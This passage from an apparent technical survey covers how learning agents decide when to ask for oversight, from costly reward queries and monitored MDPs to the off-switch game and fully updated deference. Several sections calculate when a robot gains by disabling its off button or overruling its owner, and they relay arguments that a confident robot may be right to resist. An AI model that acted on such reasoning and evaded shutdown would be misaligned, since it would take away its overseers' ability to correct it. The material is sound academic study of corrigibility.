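As in the garden, the best plan is to ask for oversight for a number of rounds and then stop for good. Working out when to stop is hard. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the exact solution for K arms and n rounds requires planning over roughly n^(2K) possible states of knowledge, which is about 10^48 for six arms and 10,000 rounds.

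### Why ordinary exploration rules fail

Reinforcement learning agents usually explore by favoring actions whose value is uncertain. An optimistic agent picks the action with the highest plausible value, while an agent using Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under it. Both rules work because the agent sees the reward of every action it takes, so it can learn from a bad choice.

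This correction disappears when asking is optional. A robot using Thompson sampling in the garden would cross the flower bed on half its deliveries. If it never asked the owner, its posterior would never change, so it would keep crossing at that rate and lose an average of 2 per delivery compared with always taking the road. Krueger and colleagues point out that trying an arm that seems worse makes sense only if the agent asks about the result. Neither rule determines when it should ask, because the expected reward is always at least c lower when it asks than when it takes the best arm without asking.

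Comparing the fee with the value of the next observation doesn't work well either, because one observation rarely changes which arm looks best. In the flower bed example, a single quick label with 70% accuracy is worth nothing. If such labels cost 0.5 each and 20 deliveries remain, a robot that values them one at a time buys none, although six independent labels would cost 3 and raise its expected reward by about 7.8.

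Krueger and colleagues therefore propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of observations in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. It pays if

c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the best arm now)

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. In the garden, one answer can change the robot's mind, so m = 1, and committing to the road has an expected regret of 1 per delivery. With α = 1, the robot would ask if it had at least four deliveries left, one too few, because the regret on the right-hand side is what a perfect answer would save. Setting α to 0.7 gives the correct minimum of five.

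They tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best of the other methods, but its performance held up better when the fee changed. Some of the other methods didn't take the fee into account and sometimes did badly as a result.

### Which rewards are worth seeing

In a full decision process, the agent also has to decide which states to ask about. Some states are unavoidable, such as the starting position in chess, and knowing their rewards can't improve the agent's choices. The robot likewise has no reason to ask what the owner thinks of it standing at the gate. The agent can also learn how the environment works without asking about rewards, so it may do best to explore first and then ask only about rewards that could affect its plan.

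One of Krueger and colleagues' methods puts this into a formula. The number of times to pay for the reward of action a in state s is

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI(s, a) / c

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI(s, a) is an estimate of what knowing this reward would add to each episode, and k sets how eager the agent is to ask. Another method simulates whole runs under different values of N, uses the same N for every state and action, and picks the value that does best.

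Krueger and colleagues compared the methods over 4,096 episodes with fees of 1 and 10. In a corridor that forks at the end, only the last two states were worth asking about, and the methods based on value of information did better because they skipped the rest. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the simulation methods did better because the value-of-information methods, though they earned more reward, spent too much on fees. With the higher fee, never asking did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was difficult and the agent started with optimistic beliefs. Krueger and colleagues caution that these small experiments aren't a rigorous evaluation.

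### When a monitor decides

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can see any reward by accepting a fixed penalty, but a real supervisor may be asleep or in another room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this with a second decision process, the monitor, alongside the environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank, written ⊥. The agent tries to maximise the sum of both rewards, whether or not it sees them.

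In the garden, the monitor's state could be whether the owner is at the window. The robot could ring the bell to bring her there, but ringing carries a penalty and she might not come. It could also wait to experiment until the morning, when she usually looks out. The two processes are kept separate because crossing the flowers is just as bad when she is away. When the robot receives a blank, it learns nothing about whether she approves.

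Blank rewards also differ from rare rewards, which are common in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that an agent with rare rewards still sees every reward, although most are zero. With a monitor, a task can be hard even if nearly all its rewards are visible and informative.

Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling steps whose reward the agent doesn't see, using 3 × 3 grids. In the first grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and could give up 0.2 to see the reward for a step. The second grid added cells with a penalty of 10. In the third, the agent pressed a button to turn monitoring on or off, and lost 0.2 for every step with monitoring on.

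| What the agent does with a blank | What it learns | Grids solved |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | To walk over penalty cells without looking, and to pay for monitoring when it expects a positive reward | None |
| Skips the update | To seek monitoring all the time, and to move at random in the third grid when monitoring is off | None |
| Learns separate values for the task and for monitoring, and maximises their sum | To walk into a wall in one corner of the third grid | First two |
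| Learns the same two values, but puts the task first | To reach the goal in the third grid without turning monitoring off | First two |
| Fills it in with the average of the rewards seen earlier for that action in that state | The best policy | All three |

The first agent in the table learned to avoid seeing penalties by avoiding monitoring. The last agent learned from the penalties it saw while monitored and took them into account whether or not it was being monitored.

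Parisi and colleagues prove that this last method eventually finds the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other. It must be able to see each reward under some circumstances. The monitor must show either the true reward or a blank. The method still took up to twice as long as a learner that saw every reward.

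### Rewards that stay hidden

The second condition often fails. If the owner never comments on the strip behind the shed, exploration will never reveal what she thinks of it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, show what an agent can still guarantee. Of all the reward functions that agree with every reward the agent could ever see, the worst gives each hidden reward its lowest possible value. The agent aims for what they call the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy under that worst function.

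Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of anything uncertain, which encourages exploration, but it assumes the worst about any reward the agent has never seen. This pessimism would stop the agent from trying actions whose rewards are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes in which the agent's only aim is to see rewards it hasn't seen before. If the agent tries an action many times without seeing its reward, it gradually stops trying to see that reward.

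With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent comes within ε of the minimax-optimal policy's value on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number is at most of the order of

|S| · |A| · H / ( ε³ · (1 − γ)^5 · ρ )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest probability, above zero, of seeing a reward. If a reward is visible one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times as high as if it were always visible. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler bandit setting that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

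The algorithm did significantly better than the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about as well on the other five. In a grid where the monitor, when switched on, showed rewards only 5% of the time, it still learned to avoid cells with hidden penalties. It needed about 30% fewer steps when the agent started with a model of how the monitor worked.

Keeping the guarantee can mean giving up a lot of reward. The robot would permanently stay off the strip behind the shed, even if the owner almost certainly didn't mind and crossing would save an hour. A Bayesian robot would use its prior and might cross. The minimax rule is safer if the prior is wrong, but the reward it gives up depends on the lowest value the designer considers possible.

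Another option is to guess hidden rewards from similar visible ones. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. With a neural network as its reward model, the robot learned to water plants properly in both halves. If it had followed a rule that assumed the worst about hidden rewards, it would not have watered the plants in the right half.

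They then added cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty that the robot never saw, and the robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and chose policies using the models that predicted the worst results. The robot had seen both plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained unfamiliar kinds of plants. The original robot watered one of these kinds about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered familiar plants more often than the original did. They could use disagreement between the models to judge where to be careful, so they didn't have to treat every hidden reward as the worst possible.

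### Delegating to avoid irreversible mistakes

All the price calculations so far assume that the robot can recover from a bad choice. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considers environments with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per round and another leads to a state that gives 0 forever, while in a second possible world the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out by itself.

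Kosoy lets the agent hand over a move to an adviser and observe the action she takes and its result. The adviser must never walk into a trap, and in every state she must have at least a small probability, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The agent holds a finite set of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and follow its best policy for a fixed interval.
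2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, it can't be a trap, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, delegate the move and update on what the adviser does.
4. Drop any hypothesis whose probability has become very low.

Let T = 1/(1 − γ) be roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. Kosoy proves that the agent's total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) and that the number of delegations grows about as fast as T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the agent would delegate ten times over 10,000 rounds, with a regret of at most 1,000. Over 100 million rounds, it would delegate a hundred times, with a regret of at most a million, or 0.01 per round.

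The adviser doesn't have to be good at the task, because the agent uses her to find out which actions are safe and works out for itself which are best. If no action is a trap, even an adviser who acts at random can meet the conditions, though an agent that always delegated to her would do badly.

Kosoy's agent already knows its reward function and is uncertain only about what its actions will do. For example, a robot might know that killing its owner's rare orchid would be terrible but not whether driving past would kill it. If the owner carries a parcel past the orchid herself, the robot learns that this is safe. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that is unsure whether she cares about the orchid. It also relies on an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake, and the bound gets much worse as the number of hypotheses increases.

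### Choosing whom to ask

A robot may also have several people to ask, some more reliable or less busy than others. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the robot knows each teacher's rationality parameter, β, in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method of this kind that picks the teacher whose next answer would most reduce the expected error in the robot's beliefs. That method ignores what the teachers cost and looks only one question ahead.

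Freedman and colleagues add both considerations. In their hidden utility bandit, each arm produces items at random, and the agent sees the item but not its utility. In each round, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher to compare two items. When it asks, it pays the teacher's fee and forgoes the utility it could have earned in that round. The teachers all have the same preferences but differ in β and fee.

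Which teacher is best depends on how long the robot will use the answer. Suppose the owner's son knows what she wants but answers more carelessly, with β = 0.3, and asking him costs 1. The owner's own quick answer has β = 0.5 and costs 3, and a long talk with her costs 6 but always gives the right answer. If the robot can buy only one of these, its expected net gain is:

| Deliveries left | Ask the son | Ask the owner | Have a long talk with the owner |
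|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.18 | −1.60 | −4 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.49 | −1 |
| 8 | 2.27 | 2.58 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.90 | 5.37 | 6 |

With two deliveries left, the robot should ask nobody. It should ask the owner's son with three to six left, ask the owner for a quick answer with seven to nine, and have the long talk with ten or more. With five left, asking the owner is better than asking nobody, but asking her son is better still.

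If the robot can ask several questions, it might start with the son and go to his mother only if his answer leaves it unsure. Freedman and colleagues' active teacher selection method makes such plans by treating the utilities as a hidden part of the world's state and searching over possible sequences of actions and answers. They tested it on recommending research papers and on evaluating COVID-19 vaccines with expensive, unreliable tests. In the recommendation task, the method did better than those that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. Choosing a particular teacher also did better than leaving the choice open.

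They deliberately kept the problems small enough for exact Bayesian updates and drew the questions at random, so the results show the benefit of choosing when and whom to ask, separately from choosing what to ask. In their model, teachers disagree only because they make errors. Freedman and colleagues note that in three well-known projects on training language models, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Where people disagree because they want different things, asking a more reliable teacher can't resolve the disagreement.

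## Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

A robot can ask its owner a question and ignore her answer, but an off button stops it whatever it believes. If the robot is certain that crossing the flower bed is worth +2, and there is any chance that she will press the button, it expects more reward from disabling the button first. This can happen even if nobody programmed the robot to value its own survival, because a machine can achieve little while it is off.

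*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot's incentive to disable its off switch can reverse if the robot is uncertain about the reward and treats its owner's use of the switch as evidence about that reward. The robot may then expect more reward from deferring, that is, from proposing an action and letting the owner allow or stop it.

### The off-switch game

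The game has one human, one robot and one action that the robot might take. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot tries to get as much value for her as it can, and it moves first:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling the button. This brings U.
- It can switch itself off, which brings 0.
- It can defer. She then either lets it go ahead, which brings U, or switches it off, which brings 0.

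Acting is worth E[U] on average. If the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferral is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of either alternative:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

Here Δ is the robot's incentive to defer to the human. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's choice reveals the sign of U before anything irreversible happens, so Δ is the value of that information.

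The robot gives even odds that crossing the flower bed is worth +2 or −10, so crossing has an expected value of −4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an owner who makes no mistakes, she will let it cross in the +2 case and switch it off in the −10 case. Deferring therefore has an expected value of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, which is higher than either alternative, so the robot waits for her decision.

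The argument requires that the human's choice be related to U. If lightning stopped the robot at random with probability p, waiting would be worth (1 − p) · E[U], which is never more than the robot could get by choosing the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that tried to add a shutdown provision to a fixed reward function. At best, that approach made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

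### When the human makes mistakes

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. Deferral is then worth E[π(U) · U], and the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = min( −P(stop) · E[U | stop], P(go) · E[U | go] )

The first term compares deferring with acting, and the second compares deferring with switching off. Both are positive only if a stop would convince the robot that the action is bad on average and a go-ahead would convince it that the action is good. So the robot prefers to defer only when it would have followed either decision willingly.

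An owner with β = 0.5 is as likely to allow the crossing as she is to answer "shortcut" rather than "round" when the robot asks about the route. The robot would act on either answer, so deferring to her and asking her are both worth 0.70.

Asking and deferring have different values if she is less reliable. The robot can ignore a useless answer, so free advice is never worth less than 0. Deferral can have a negative value because her decision is final. At β = 0, she presses the button at random, and deferral is worth −2. When β is below about 0.2, the robot does better to take the road without consulting her than to defer.

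A confident robot also loses the incentive to defer, even with the same owner:

| Probability that she doesn't mind | Act at once | Defer to a faultless owner | Defer to an owner with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

The robot stops deferring to the imperfect owner when it is about 95% sure that she doesn't mind. If she then stopped it, it would still be 84% sure, and crossing is worthwhile whenever it is more than 83% sure. From that point on, the robot expects overruling her to serve her better than obeying her.

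Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also show that a robot with no uncertainty about U is willing to defer only if the human never makes a mistake.

They also work out the incentive for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

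Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of a go-ahead rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's own best guess. The second term is what corrections would cost if they came at random, like lightning. The first is what the robot gains because they are related to U. For a human who follows the choice formula, π′ equals β · π · (1 − π), as Hadfield-Menell shows in his dissertation, so the gain is small if β is low or if she nearly always makes the same choice.

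Even with a faultless human, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks quickly as it learns. If the mean of U is 1, deferral adds 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. These figures come from a formula that assumes the bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both that assumption and the one about how the human errs, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the human's mistakes.

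A designer could keep the robot's incentive to defer strong by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then make worse decisions. For example, if the evidence justifies 99% confidence but the designer fixes the robot's belief at 50%, the robot will always defer to the owner with β = 0.5 and get 1.45 on average instead of 1.88. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of an unknown customer's U. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

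### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their game, in which the button is the robot's only source of information about the reward. If the robot had another source, it might disable the button, learn about the reward from that source, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the owner writes clearly in a diary whether she minds the robot crossing. With β = 0.5, deferral is worth 0.70. Reading the diary and then deferring is worth 0.73, because the robot takes the road if she minds, but she mistakenly stops 27% of the crossings she would have welcomed. Disabling the button and reading the diary is worth 1.

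Ordinary feedback has the same effect. If the owner answers "shortcut" when the robot asks about the route, the robot becomes 99% sure that she doesn't mind. The last row of the table then applies, and the robot expects more reward from disabling the button than from leaving it on. If she did press the button, the probability that she doesn't mind would fall only to 97%, and the robot would still prefer to cross, so it no longer has a reason to defer to her.

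The robot defers because the human knows something about the reward that it doesn't. But it can learn this by watching her and asking her questions, and the better it learns, the less it gains from letting her intervene. Once it has updated on everything it can observe, it has no further reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. This is called the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the objection as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The essay's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people want.

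The same problem can arise in the garden example. Suppose a programmer lists three equally likely values for crossing the flower bed, +1, +2 and +3, and forgets that the value might be negative. The robot expects a reward of 2 from crossing. Deferring to an owner with β = 0.5 is worth only 1.51, because the robot considers every stop a mistake. However often she presses the button, the robot only becomes more confident that crossing is worth +1 rather than +3. It is uncertain about the reward, but it has no reason to stop because every value it considers is positive.

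In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses several scenarios to show that errors in the programmed set of reward functions can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues that a shutdown mechanism should ideally work as long as programmers have correctly implemented one small, verified module, even if the prior or the reward functions contain mistakes. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of achieving this.

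One reply to the objection is that a fully updated robot may be right to resist. If its model is correct and it is 99% sure, crossing without permission serves the owner better on average than letting her make the decision, by her own standards. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot in an assistance game shuts down whenever an attentive human would want it to:

- It has learned what the human wants.
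- It can observe everything she observes.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- She never asks it to shut down when carrying on would be better.

Under these conditions the robot has no need of evidence from the button, because it can already tell when shutting down is best.

This reply doesn't help someone who wants an off button in case the model is wrong. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can specify a prior and a model of human behaviour that lead to the right reward, given enough data. If someone can, it does little harm for the agent to stop deferring once it has finished learning. Otherwise, the agent's uncertainty about the reward doesn't protect against a wrong model.

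Another reply is that a robot need never become fully certain. Several reward functions may indeed fit everything a person does, however long the robot watches. But this kind of uncertainty gives the robot no reason to defer if all those reward functions lead her to use the button in the same way, because a press then can't help the robot tell them apart.

Uncertainty about changing circumstances is more helpful. The owner might have noticed a nest in the flower bed this morning. If the robot thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that she can see something that makes crossing worth −10, it still has a reason to defer to her at β = 0.5, however well it knows her general wishes. An owner who said "shortcut" yesterday but lunges for the button today has probably seen something new. The calculation that left the robot 97% sure modeled her poorly because it treated the lunge as an independent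 slip.

The argument for deferral also assumes that the robot maximises expected reward. Suppose β = 0.5. A robot that ranks each option by its reward under the most favourable hypothesis values crossing at 2 and deferring at 1.46, so it disables the button even when the hypotheses are equally likely. A robot that ranks each option by its reward under the least favourable hypothesis values deferring at −0.07 and the road at 0, so it goes round by road without consulting her. Neither robot values evidence as an expected-reward maximiser does.

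### When the human doesn't see everything

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the robot each have private information. The human is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal, and waiting for her carries no penalty, but the best joint plan sometimes has the robot act without giving her a chance to stop it.

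Their example is an assistant that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant gets a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Her operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
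|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running unknown code has an average value of (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the average is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. With these choices, the average over all four cases is 1.

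The pair does better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 immediately and asks only about code for version 2.0. She can then infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0, and she approves it only if she has that version. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant thus bypasses her when the worst outcome is mild and waits for her when it is a crash. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal plan.

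If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve both good combinations and refuse both bad ones, for an average of 2. More generally, if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision. If one side already knows everything the other does, it can make every decision without communication. So an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing more than it does. The second case resembles fully updated deference.

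Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less. Limited communication can also reduce deferral, although extra information or communication never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. A designer therefore can't assume that a better-informed supervisor will get more chances to intervene.

### Asking and overseeing as separate choices

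The off-switch game also assumes that the human is watching when the robot waits for her. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead lets her choose whether to oversee. At each step, an agent with a fixed, already trained policy proposes an action and chooses either to carry it out ("play") or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees.

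Their main theorem doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what the human wants. It applies to a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks how a player's own value changes when only that player changes policy. It also requires that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by acting without asking in a state where it used to ask, the function rises. The human's value rises by at least as much, so the change can't harm her.

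Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to satisfy these requirements. It makes the theorem almost trivial, because anything that helps one player helps the other. The hard part is finding a reward that represents the human's interests. Overman and Bayati's shared reward penalises unsafe actions, as well as asking and overseeing, so a designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

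This was tested on a grid where lava had appeared on the agent's usual route after training. The simulated human didn't know the goal and could only substitute a random safe action. The agent and the human both learned from the shared reward. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the two ended up asking and overseeing 28.2% of the time.

A second experiment used 144 tasks with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't say for how long. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer learned to oversee in 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. Both the agent and the overseer were language models, so the experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate when someone has already marked which situations are risky. It did not test whether a person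 would learn when to oversee.

### When a request is a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds uncertainty about the reward to this choice between asking and playing. The human knows what she wants, the robot knows how good its proposed action is, and neither has the other's information.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound or about to give way. The operator can't see this from the floor, but she knows how much she values each outcome:

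| Outcome | Probability if the bracket is failing | Probability if it is sound | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | 0.70 | 0 | −1,000 |
| The robot drops the item | 0.20 | 0 | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pick 30% faster | 0 | 0.80 | +500 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0 | 0.15 | +200 |

The grab is worth 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840 on average if the bracket is failing, and 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the bracket is failing, so her own estimate is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, and she trusts the robot.

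Asking for review carries a penalty of 100, while the review itself carries none. If the operator treats a request as routine, it doesn't change her estimate, and she lets the grab go ahead. The robot would incur the penalty without changing the outcome, so it doesn't ask. When the bracket is failing, the stack still comes down, even though the robot knows about the danger and the operator would want to stop the grab.

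Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request tells the operator that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know for certain that she is this kind of operator. It gives a probability of 0.5 to her being someone who would want the grab to go ahead even with a failing bracket, in which case the request is wasted. Averaged over both kinds of operator and both states of the bracket, the agreement gains

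0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

compared with never asking. When the bracket really is failing and the operator does care, the gain is 840 − 100 = 740.

The agreement is worthwhile whenever the robot's probability that she cares is above 100/840, or about 0.12. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are, because the robot asks only after finding one. But if she ignores the meaning of a request, she oversees only when she already thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. At 0.30, she doesn't oversee. Tong attributes the avoidable harm to this lack of credible communication, and suggests making requests scarce so that they carry information. If the robot asked before every grab, she would again learn nothing from its requests.

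Repetition can also solve the problem, but the first grab loses 840 on average. Suppose the same hazard persists and the robot goes ahead without asking. Any of the three outcomes possible with a failing bracket would push the operator's estimate that the bracket is failing above 0.34, so she would be ready to oversee after a single grab. Even a normal pick followed by instability would raise her estimate from 0.30 to 0.46, because that outcome is twice as likely when the bracket is failing.

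Alternatively, the robot can start asking before the operator responds to requests. Tong considers an operator who learns from each request but doesn't act on it until the next round, so the first warning doesn't prevent the harm but later ones do. With a discount factor of 0.9, always warning about hazards is better than never warning if the robot's probability that she cares is above 0.13, slightly higher than the 0.12 needed when she responds at once. Tong doesn't establish whether always warning is better than letting her learn from the first accident, or what the best policy over many rounds would be.

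## When the evidence misleads

The argument that the robot should leave its off button alone, like most of the earlier calculations, assumes that the robot models its owner correctly. If the model is wrong, her answers can make the robot more confident while making its decisions worse.

### Trusting the owner too much

In the flower bed example, crossing is worth +2 or −10 at even odds, and the robot expects to gain 0.70 by asking the owner which route she prefers, assuming β = 0.5. Suppose she is on the phone and answers at random. Half the time she says "shortcut", and the robot crosses because it is now 99% sure that she doesn't mind. Her answer carried no information, so these crossings still average −4, and asking yields an average of ½ × (−4) = −2. If the robot hadn't asked, it would have taken the road and got 0.

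Asking again makes things worse. Each "shortcut" answer multiplies the odds that she doesn't mind by 109, while each "round" answer only multiplies them by 0.27. After ten random answers, five of each, the robot puts the odds at more than 20 million to one. A robot this confident also has no incentive to leave its off button working.

Her answers don't have to be completely random to cause this. Suppose she does mind but says "shortcut" by mistake in a share q of her answers. In the long run, the robot becomes sure that she doesn't mind if

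q · log(109) > (1 − q) · log(1/0.27)

which holds when q is above about 22%. With enough data, a Bayesian learner settles on the hypothesis that predicts the answers best. If every hypothesis comes with the wrong model of the human, the best predictor may be the wrong reward.

At the flower bed, trusting her too little does less harm than trusting her too much. A robot that assumes a β below about 0.2 takes the road whatever she says and gets 0. It misses at most 1, the value of a faultless answer, whereas a robot that follows random answers loses 2.

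Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations and give three reasons for it:

- If the human never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best explanations of her choices at any assumed β.
- The higher the assumed β, the more certain the robot becomes after each choice.
- If she makes a mistake that loses an amount ℓ of true reward, the probability of her choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β · ℓ). A high assumed β therefore counts her mistakes heavily against the truth.

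An owner who minds loses 10 by answering "shortcut". The robot gives this mistake a probability of about 0.007 if it assumes β = 0.5, and about 0.00005 if it assumes β = 1.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low estimate of β when an accurate one isn't available. That is good advice when the robot's default is safe, as it is at the flower bed. It is riskier at the clover, where crossing is worth +2 or −1 and the robot crosses if it learns nothing. Ignoring a faultless owner there loses 0.5 on average, while following a random one loses 0.25. Before choosing a low β, a designer should check what the robot will do if it disregards people.

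### Estimating β for each activity

Researchers can measure β instead of guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues first give a person a known reward function and ask for feedback that follows it. For each type of feedback, they then find the β that makes the person's choices most likely. Because the reward is known, they can estimate β even though only the product of β and the reward affects the person's choices.

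They tested this in grids of coloured cells. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then five more on an unknown reward that the robot had to learn. When the feedback was very noisy, a robot with a fitted β had much less regret than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

People also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators with three biases: short-sightedness, attention only to the most intense moments, and too much optimism or pessimism about what would happen. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two but not the third. The best β for an optimist changed from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't carry over to an unknown one. Even where fitting helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did far better.

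*Human irrationality* (2021) found, in random decision processes and a driving simulation, that modelling a biased person wrongly, by assuming the choice formula, did much more damage than the differences between the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice another. The robot assumes she considered both and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. It would not have concluded this if it had known she was short-sighted.

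Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small biases in the model of the human can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. For a similar problem in the garden, suppose crossing a rare orchid bed is worth −1,000, and the owner presses the wrong key 1% of the time. If the robot assumes that her mistakes follow the choice formula with β = 0.5, it infers from unlimited answers that crossing is worth 2 · log(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −9.2. It would then accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of hitting the orchids to save a minute or two.

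Hong and Bhatia also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so that better models of people guarantee better rewards. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and that researchers have tried both adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. Learning it from data requires an assumption from outside the data, because an owner with β = −0.5 and the opposite reward would give the same answers as one with β = 0.5. Her answers alone can't show whether she minds and answers carefully, or doesn't mind and tends to answer against her own preferences.

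### Reliability changes which question is best

The value of β also affects which activity the robot should choose. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations carry more information than comparisons when the person is highly rational, but less when she makes many mistakes, even if β is the same for both. A demonstrator can choose from a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward. As β falls, she is more likely to choose one of these uninformative trajectories. In a comparison, the robot chooses both options, so it can leave out uninformative ones.

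The rule that a robot should begin with demonstrations and then refine what it has learned with comparisons is less reliable when people demonstrate poorly. If the controls are awkward, for example, a robot that assumes the same level of human rationality (β = 1) for every type of feedback may keep asking for demonstrations that it then misreads.

Ghosal and colleagues separated these two errors in a simulation that set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Some robots used the correct values to choose questions, some to interpret the answers, and some for both. The correct values mattered most for choosing questions, because the default greatly underestimated how reliable comparisons were. In another simulation, where the default was too high for every activity, the correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

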